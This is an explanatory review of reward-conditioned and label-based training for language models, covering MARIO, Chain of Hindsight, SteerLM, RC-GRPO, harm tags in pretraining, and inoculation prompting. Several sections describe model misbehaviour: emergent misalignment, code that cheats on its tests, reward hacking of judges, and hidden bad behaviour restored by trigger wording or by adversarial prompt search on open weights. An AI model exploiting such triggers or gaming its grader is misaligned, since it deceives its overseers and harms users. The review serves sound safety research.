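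Labelling can also work alongside a method that makes bad text less likely. Lu and colleagues tested Quark, a labelling method, and unlikelihood training, separately and together, to stop a smaller GPT-2 from repeating itself. People gave the text an average rating of 2.77 with Quark, 3.00 with unlikelihood training and 3.87 with both, compared with 1.96 for ordinary training.

### Several rewards at once

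A single score may hide a conflict between qualities. *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) presents MARIO, which extends Quark by giving each text several labels. The model has 0.7 billion parameters and writes a short explanation before answering a question. Separate labels show whether the explanation is plausible, avoids repetition and supports the right answer, and whether the model's own answer is correct.

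One version uses all the labels from the start, and the other introduces them one at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Filtering for correct answers | All labels at once | Labels added in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.6 | 61.6 | 60.3 | 65.1 |
| QuaRel | 77.0 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 79.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 63.7 | 65.9 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
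| NumerSense | 46.2 | 51.8 | 55.3 | 54.3 |

The better version of MARIO beats filtering by about 3.5 points on two tests and by less than half a point on the others. Neither version is better on every test, so a developer would have to try both. People preferred MARIO's explanations to those from ordinary fine-tuning in 67% to 83% of cases, depending on the test. Like Quark, MARIO collects new samples during training, so its gain over ordinary fine-tuning doesn't come from labels alone.

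### Labels for assistants in 2023

Several groups tried labelling as a simpler way to train assistants. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) puts two answers to the same question into one training sequence, for example "Bad:" with a poor answer and then "Good:" with a better one. The model learns to write the second answer with the first in view. To discourage copying, the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens. When the trained model is used, the prompt ends with a positive label.

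In the Chain of Hindsight paper, 75 hired people compared a 6-billion-parameter model trained with the method against other models. They preferred Chain of Hindsight to PPO-based RLHF by 45.3% to 30.8% on summaries, with the rest tied, and by 36.9% to 23.4% on dialogues. They also preferred it to ordinary labelled fine-tuning, which uses one answer per sequence, by 42.3% to 29.6% on summaries and 36.8% to 22.1% on dialogues.

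Chain of Hindsight scored highest on automatic measures of summary quality, followed by RLHF, with ordinary labelling close behind. Most of Chain of Hindsight's advantage seems to come from showing the model both answers together, which requires pairs, as DPO does. On small models, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. More detailed wording for the labels made little difference, and people saw no difference in 74% of comparisons.

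*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) objected that RLHF fixes a model's values in training, so users can't adjust them afterwards. Its method trains a judge on human ratings, uses the judge to label conversations with numerical scores for several qualities, such as helpfulness and humour, and then fine-tunes a model on the labelled conversations. Users can request a different combination of scores each time. *HelpSteer* (2023) used a judge with 13 billion parameters, which predicted nine qualities, and a main model with 70 billion.

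NVIDIA reported that a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 655.75 on the Vicuna benchmark, compared with 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with RLHF. The models differed in size and origin, so the gap is weak evidence of how the training methods compare.

OpenChat, an open model from the same year, was trained on conversations labelled by source, with one label for answers by GPT-4 and another for answers by the weaker GPT-3.5. This method needs no judge, but it treats a poor answer by GPT-4 as better than a good one by GPT-3.5.

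Labelled models can also drift a long way from the original model, and ordinary labelled fine-tuning has no penalty to prevent this. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) compares DPO on dialogues with ALT, which uses short written feedback as labels, and with an adapted version of SteerLM. ALT's perplexity was similar to DPO's, while SteerLM's was very large.

### A comparison on the same model

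Wang and colleagues ran one of the more careful comparisons, testing PPO, repeated DPO and SteerLM on Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and using the same judge for all three. They also developed SteerLM 2.0, because ordinary labelled training does not include a check that the model's answers get the scores requested in the prompt.

In SteerLM 2.0, the labelled model writes ten answers to each prompt. The judge's predictions and Bayes' rule give each answer a target share $w_i$, and the model's current probabilities give it a share $b_i$. Training then follows

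$$\sum_i (w_i - b_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x, c).$$

At the start, every $b_i$ is 0.1. An answer with a target share of 0.4 moves up with a weight of 0.3, and one with a target share of 0.02 moves down with a weight of 0.08. Unlike ordinary labelling, this update lowers the probability of answers that don't fit the requested label.

MT Bench contains complex requests with follow-up questions, and GPT-4 rates the answers out of 10. TruthfulQA measures whether a model favours true statements over common misconceptions. AlpacaEval consists mostly of simple requests, and its scores here are corrected for length. More than half of the questions in Arena Hard are difficult programming questions. The last three columns are percentages.

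| Training | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without labels | 7.96 | 60.3 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 63.2 | 30.7 | 41.8 |
| Repeated DPO | 8.09 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 59.1 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT Bench, DPO on TruthfulQA and Arena Hard, and PPO on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which versions of the models to keep, so its scores are probably somewhat too high. The standard error on AlpacaEval is about 1.4 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena Hard extend more than 2 points either way, so several of these differences could be due to chance. DPO may lead on TruthfulQA because the more helpful answer in the training data was nearly always the more correct one.

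The first and fifth rows show the effect of adding labels to the same conversations. The MT Bench score rose, but the other three fell slightly. Most of these conversations came from a strong language model and were already good. The result was very different with Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers whose quality varies widely:

| Training on Open Assistant | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
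|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 6.75 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 9.8 |
| With labels | 7.44 | 57.1 | 20.9 | 19.2 |

Labels improved every score here, though some of the gain may come from length, since the average answer grew from 676 to 1,001 characters. The model trained with labels still did much worse than one trained without labels on the better conversations. Training on better data, when a developer can obtain it, seems to help more than labelling poor data.

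### Written feedback as the request

Luo and colleagues replaced scores with written critiques. Their base model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem. For each problem with both right and wrong answers, they kept one of each. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote a critique of each answer, and the base model learned to write the answer when given its critique first.

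In a second stage, the model was prompted to write new answers that would receive positive critiques. GPT-5-nano critiqued these answers, and the model was then trained on each answer preceded by its actual critique. If the model wrote a muddled answer when asked for a "correct and clear" one, it learned to associate that answer with a negative critique.

Luo and colleagues compared this with filtering and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

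| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers only | 30.4% |
| Fine-tuning on all answers, with critiques | 28.8% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |
| Correct answers only, then GRPO | 37.1% |
| Critiques, then new answers with critiques | 38.7% |

With fixed data, filtering scored 1.6 points higher. It had the advantage of reliable information about which answers were right, which developers often lack outside mathematics. With new answers, the critique method and GRPO were about level. The 0.3-point difference is less than the effect of one question on a 30-question test, and two of the five tests are that short. The critique method's 38.7% also depended on the settings. With the default of one update per round of new answers, it reached only 35.3%.

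GPT-5-nano scored the reward-conditioned model's answers lower than the GRPO model's, even though they were correct about as often. The GRPO model was trained directly on those scores, so it may have learned to raise them in ways unrelated to correctness.

Requests strongly affected the trained model's answers. On one test, it got 68.5% right when asked for an accurate, clear answer and 17.1% when asked for an incoherent one. But some requests made training unstable. When Luo and colleagues requested concise answers, the answers got shorter in each round and the loss fluctuated. Short answers received critiques praising their brevity, and training on those critiques made the next answers shorter still. The researchers had to remove critiques that mentioned length.

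They also tried training the model to write the critique after reading the answer, just as Fan and colleagues put their labels after the text. Accuracy fell to 9.1%, far below the base model's. The critiques were short and general, so they probably taught the model little about mathematics. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that, with methods that revise answers in response to criticism, a model may also learn to follow a critique even when it is wrong.

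### Requested rewards inside preference training

Labels can also go into the prompts for DPO. Suppose a judge scores two answers 4 and 2. The first answer is preferred when the requested score is 4, and the second when it is 2. Training on both versions teaches the model to follow the requested score. Unlike ordinary labelling, this method also includes a term that directly lowers the probability of a poor answer when a good one is requested. However, the developer again needs two answers to every prompt, with scores that are comparable across prompts.

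For GRPO, labels can solve a different problem. With $R_j$ as the reward of answer $j$, and $\mu$ and $s$ as the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, GRPO trains on the advantage

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu}{s + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every answer in the group succeeds, or every answer fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. A model that succeeds 95% of the time will write eight successful answers in a row for about two thirds of its groups.

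Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *RC-GRPO*, use labels to restore the variety. They first fine-tune a model on successful and failed attempts at tasks that involve several calls to software tools, each labelled high-reward or low-reward. During GRPO, they draw a label at random for each attempt in a group. If the two labels are equally common and lead to success 95% and 5% of the time, fewer than one in 100 groups of eight attempts will have identical results. When the trained model is used, the prompt always carries the high-reward label.

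The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use.

| First stage | Second stage | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25 | 0.00 |
| Successful attempts only | GRPO | 48.75 | 35.00 |
| Successful attempts only | GRPO with labels | 46.25 | 35.00 |
| All attempts, with labels | GRPO | 73.75 | 46.25 |
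| All attempts, with labels | GRPO with labels | 85.00 | 48.75 |

The first stage made the larger difference. Replacing fine-tuning on successful attempts with labelled training on all attempts raised the scores by 25 and 11 points, even when ordinary GRPO followed. This is good evidence that labelling works better than filtering, though the labelled version also had extra data, namely the failed attempts that Zhong and colleagues generated. Adding labels to GRPO without the first stage gave no benefit, because the model had never learned what they meant.

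The evidence for using labels during GRPO is weaker. The percentages come from a test of only 80 tasks, on which Qwen solved nine more with second-stage labels and Llama solved two more. Even the gain on Qwen is less than twice its standard error. The model can also learn only so much from the extra variety. If all the high-reward attempts succeed and all the low-reward ones fail, the advantages separate the two labels but don't distinguish between the successful attempts.

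## What happens to behaviour that is labelled bad

Zhong and colleagues trained models to fail on request so that reinforcement learning would have failures to compare with successes. A failed tool call does little harm, but labelled training also leaves the finished model able to write insults, insecure code and dangerous medical advice.

The model still learns to produce behaviour that is labelled bad. The argument for accepting this is that the model can be kept from showing the behaviour by conditioning it on the "good" label. Under that label, an ideal model never writes a text that its judge always marks bad, however common that text is in the training data. Seeing bad text should also help the model recognise it, for instance when a user asks whether a program has a security hole.

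The argument against this approach is that the model can still write the text labelled "bad", and that things other than the label can trigger it. When a prompt has no label, the model infers which one applies, as Higuchi and colleagues' models did with unlabelled strings.

Suppose a model always insults the user under "bad" and never under "good". If the prompt has no label and a polite question makes "bad" 1% likely, one answer in 100 is an insult. A prompt that resembles the bad training text might raise that to 30%. Putting "good" in front may not prevent insults, because a real network responds to the label and the rest of the prompt together. In Korbak and colleagues' 2023 tests, the most effective hostile prompt got more personal data out of the model trained with labels than out of the ordinary one.

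### Harm labels in pretraining

Google used harm labels in PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023. According to *Dolma* (2024), which reviews what developers disclose about their training data, Google identified toxic text with its Perspective service and used control tokens to deal with it. Google gave too little detail for others to reproduce the method.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. They inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe passages until the tags made up 5% of the sequence, and left safe text untagged.

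A search procedure called SafeBeam uses this label to help filter out harmful text as the model writes, rather than to request such text. SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations, checks the probability the model assigns to the label as the next token in each, and discards the half where that probability is highest. It then picks the most likely candidates from the rest.

Maini and colleagues used other measures besides the tags. They had a language model rewrite unsafe pages as careful explanations, turn the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and turn those refusals into moral lessons. The table shows how often the resulting models complied with harmful requests. All of them had gone through safety fine-tuning and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals.

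| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags | about 8% |

The measures other than tags account for about 19 of the 30 points between raw text and the best model. The remaining drop, from 20% to 8%, seems to include the effects of both SafeBeam and training on the tags, so the tags alone could account for much less.

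Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only during fine-tuning, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. They conclude that the tags have to be there from the start. But that model had ordinary pretraining, apparently without the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of when the tags were added.

The second row of the table supports keeping some record of bad text. Training on only the safest pages made the model easier to misuse, although it did about as well as the raw-text model on nine standard tests (42.7% on average, against 42.8%). Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Their rewritten pages show that a developer can keep the subject matter without using labels or training the model to write the harmful version.

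### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Developers sometimes have to fine-tune on examples that combine a useful skill with a bad habit, such as programs that cheat on their tests. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, and separately Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, found a simple way to reduce the bad habit, which both groups published in 2025 under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. They put an instruction asking for the habit before each training example, then leave it out when the model is used. The model then shows the habit much less.

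In a harmless example, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model used both in all its answers. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

The instruction works like a "bad" label written in plain words. Tan and colleagues suggest that it makes the habit less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. When there are two possible answers, training pushes the model towards the one in the training data with a strength proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that answer. If an instruction to cheat raises $p$ from 0.01 to 0.9, $1 - p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and the push becomes about a tenth as strong.

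By this account, an instruction should work better the more strongly it brings out the habit before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between these two measures in four cases. In Tan and colleagues' tests, a meaningless string did not work as an instruction. The "good" and "bad" tokens that Korbak and colleagues used were also meaningless at first, but their models could learn what the tokens meant by comparing good and bad text. Inoculation can work even if all the training examples are bad, as long as the developer can describe what is wrong with them.

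The main use so far has been against emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated this broader misbehaviour. But the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, perhaps because it mentioned malice but not code.

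Small changes in wording also matter. In a test on agreeing with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". In preliminary tests, longer training weakened the protection. Two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

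An inoculated model normally runs without a label, so it has to infer whether the training instruction applies. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that it can easily infer this wrongly. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each model its name, in the answer format of those 90 examples.

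Without inoculation, models claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Seven of the ten inoculated models did so in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was absent. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases, and "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought it back between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The models had apparently learned to respond more to the sentence's form than to its meaning.

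The results depend on the wording, however. When Dubiński and colleagues used an instruction about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might, only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

Leaving out labels doesn't prevent this kind of leakage. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversations, with no instruction about either. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template. The code format had become an unintended label. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary questions would conclude that the harmful examples had no effect.

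Training a model on its own answers seems to reduce the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to. With that instruction in the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers, instructions similar or opposite to the original had no effect. Training on its own answers did not reliably help Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them.

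These experiments are closer to how companies train their models, since reinforcement learning also uses the model's own answers. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes repairing the inoculated model by fine-tuning it to answer prompts that include the training instruction as it does when the instruction is absent.

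Some of this leakage may not occur in reward-conditioned models, because they can be given a "good" label in every prompt and have been trained on many examples of what follows it. By contrast, an inoculated model given the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" has not been trained to respond to that sentence.

### Labels that users cannot type

A developer could avoid the problem of users writing the label by using one that they can't write. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model. They trained the model on 300 million tokens of invented documents in which AI systems misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it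 without the token.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. None of the prompts contains the special token, only ordinary words.

| Model and system prompt | Requests for advice | Six other tests |
|---|---|---|
| No quarantine documents, ordinary prompt | 49 | 41 |
| Quarantine documents, ordinary prompt | 21 | 17 |
| The same model, "in quarantine mode" | 51 | 37 |
| The same model, "in simulation mode" | 43 | 33 |
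| The same model, "in sandbox mode" | 38 | 27 |

The documents more than halved misalignment after the fine-tuning on risky advice, but putting the plain word "quarantine" in the prompt undid nearly all of the benefit. The same prompts had almost no effect before that fine-tuning. Inoculation with an ordinary English instruction did better than the documents on requests for advice and about as well on the other tests.

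More documents did not help either. In a separate series of runs, misalignment on requests for advice was 26% with 300 million tokens of documents and 38% with 1.8 billion. Every document contains both an example of bad behaviour and a statement of where that behaviour belongs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that in large amounts the examples may affect the model more than the statements do. If so, harm labels in pretraining could have the same problem, because the amount of bad text there can be far larger.

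Africa and Holmes remove the label before release. They first train a new token to represent the bad behaviour, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without that behaviour and keeping the rest of the model fixed. They then fine-tune the model on a mix of bad examples preceded by the token and clean examples without it. Finally, they delete the token from the vocabulary so that users cannot enter it.

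The experiment compared the deleted token with an English label, combining each with clean examples. A Qwen model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports with the English label gave misaligned answers to 32% of unrelated questions when someone typed that label or something close to it. With the deleted token instead, the same English prompts produced misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. On the sports and finance tasks, none of 21 kinds of typed prompt made the deleted-token model noticeably more dangerous than it had been before training.

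The method failed on two other behaviours, harassment and agreeing with users' wrong answers to maths problems. Qwen agreed with wrong answers 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 17.7% with the English label and 27.4% with the deleted token. For harassment, typed requests for abuse worked better on models trained with the deleted token than on those trained with the English label.

Even where the method works, it hides the behaviour without deleting it. Africa and Holmes gave an attacker the models' weights and an automatic search for effective prompts. On a Gemma model, the search restored the bad behaviour almost as much as it did with an English label, and on an OLMo model about half as much. It failed on Qwen. This attack matters most for open models, because anyone can download their weights.

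GRAFT, another method from 2026, sends what the model learns from bad examples into extra parameters and deletes those parameters before release. In most of Africa and Holmes' tests, it left less of the bad behaviour than training with the deleted token did, but it could also remove useful abilities. When the bad behaviour was writing programs that pass only the visible tests, Gemma wrote correct code for 32.3% of problems after GRAFT and 62.8% after training with the deleted token.

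### Requesting a reward or maximising it

Some researchers have argued that requesting a high reward from a model is safer than training the model to maximise reward, as RLHF does. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks*, which introduces software for training on numerical reward labels, lists several essays that make this case. They worry that RLHF pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, including text that exploits the raters' mistakes. Requesting a high reward should produce only the kind of text that people have already written and rated highly, so the results should be more varied and less strange.

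In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks compares optimizing for a reward and imitating high-reward behaviour to two ways of making a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image until a classifier gives it the highest possible cat score produces a mess of whiskers and ears. An image generator trained on captioned pictures produces something that looks like a cat. Similarly, if the people who recorded the training data never knocked over a vase, a model that imitates their best work is unlikely to knock one over, even if the reward doesn't account for vases.

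The argument holds only if the demonstrations are safe, but web text includes plenty of deception and bad advice, and a judge will have marked some of it good. Sceptics also point out that both methods produce the same kind of model, one that gives a probability for each possible next token. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated samples, gave answers about as repetitive as those people had blamed on RLHF.

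How much safety a request provides depends on how extreme it is. Let $h$ be the share of recorded texts that fool the judge, and $q$ the share that carry the requested label. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{fools the judge} \mid \text{label}) \le \frac{h}{q}.$$

If one text in 1,000 fools the judge and the label covers the top 10%, at most 1% of an ideal model's output will fool the judge. If the label covers only the top 0.1%, all of the output might. RLHF can produce a much larger share of these texts than the 10% label allows. If they score 10 points higher than all the others, RLHF with $\beta = 1$ raises their share from 0.1% to 96%.

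Kumar and colleagues proposed sampling the requested reward with an exponential preference for high values, which leads to the same policy as RLHF with a KL penalty. Marks considers this the riskiest way to use a labelled model, and prefers to request a fixed percentile of past rewards. Safety therefore comes from requesting a moderate reward, not from the labels alone.

A numerical label can be set to a value that appears nowhere in the data. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* mentions asking for a reward of 2, when the highest in training was 1, as a possible way to get better results. For such a value $q$ is zero, so the bound offers no protection.

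Retraining on the model's own output also weakens the bound. Suppose the texts that fool the judge always get the top scores, and each new model learns only from the previous one's output, with the top 10% labelled as best. When asked for the best label, the first model fools the judge 1% of the time, the second 10% and the third every time. Marks recognises that enough retraining could make reward hacking look normal, and suggests drawing a fixed share of the data, perhaps half, from the original human record in each round. In this worst case, that delays the 100% rate by only one round, with successive models fooling the judge 1%, 5.5%, 28% and 100% of the time. If the model's own output made up just 5% of the data, the rate would settle at about 2%, but the model would also improve more slowly.

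Marks expects bad strategies to spread slowly enough for people to notice and label them bad. He proposed experiments to test this but reported no results. In a 2025 study by Luo and colleagues, the effect of requesting concise answers escalated over repeated rounds, which is some evidence against his view. But the model trained with labels seemed to learn less about pleasing the judge than the one trained with GRPO, which offers his view some support.

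### Whether labels draw attention to the grader

A model trained on a judge's scores learns much about what that judge prefers. It might also learn to look for a grader in every situation and put the grader ahead of the user. O'Brien and colleagues list reward seeking among the problems that may arise during reinforcement learning, where the model itself receives the reward. In labelled training, the score only provides information about the text that follows, and the model gains nothing by writing high-scoring text.

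Korbak et al., Maini et al. and Cui et al. did not test whether their labels had this effect. Cui et al. did report a result that looks a little like it. With the high label in the prompt, their model often ignored the function name the user had given. A simpler explanation is that the model was imitating the programs that the judge scored highly, which may have tended to use descriptive names.

The closest evidence comes from the programs that cheat on their tests, and it's mildly reassuring. One of the instructions that Wichers and colleagues used in training told the model that it was "being judged based on whether your code makes the test below pass". When the instruction was removed, models trained with it cheated less than models trained on the same programs without it. The instruction seems to have tied the cheating to prompts that mention a grader. A more direct test would describe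 a grader with unusual preferences in an unlabelled prompt, and check whether a model trained on real quality labels follows those preferences more than one trained on shuffled labels.
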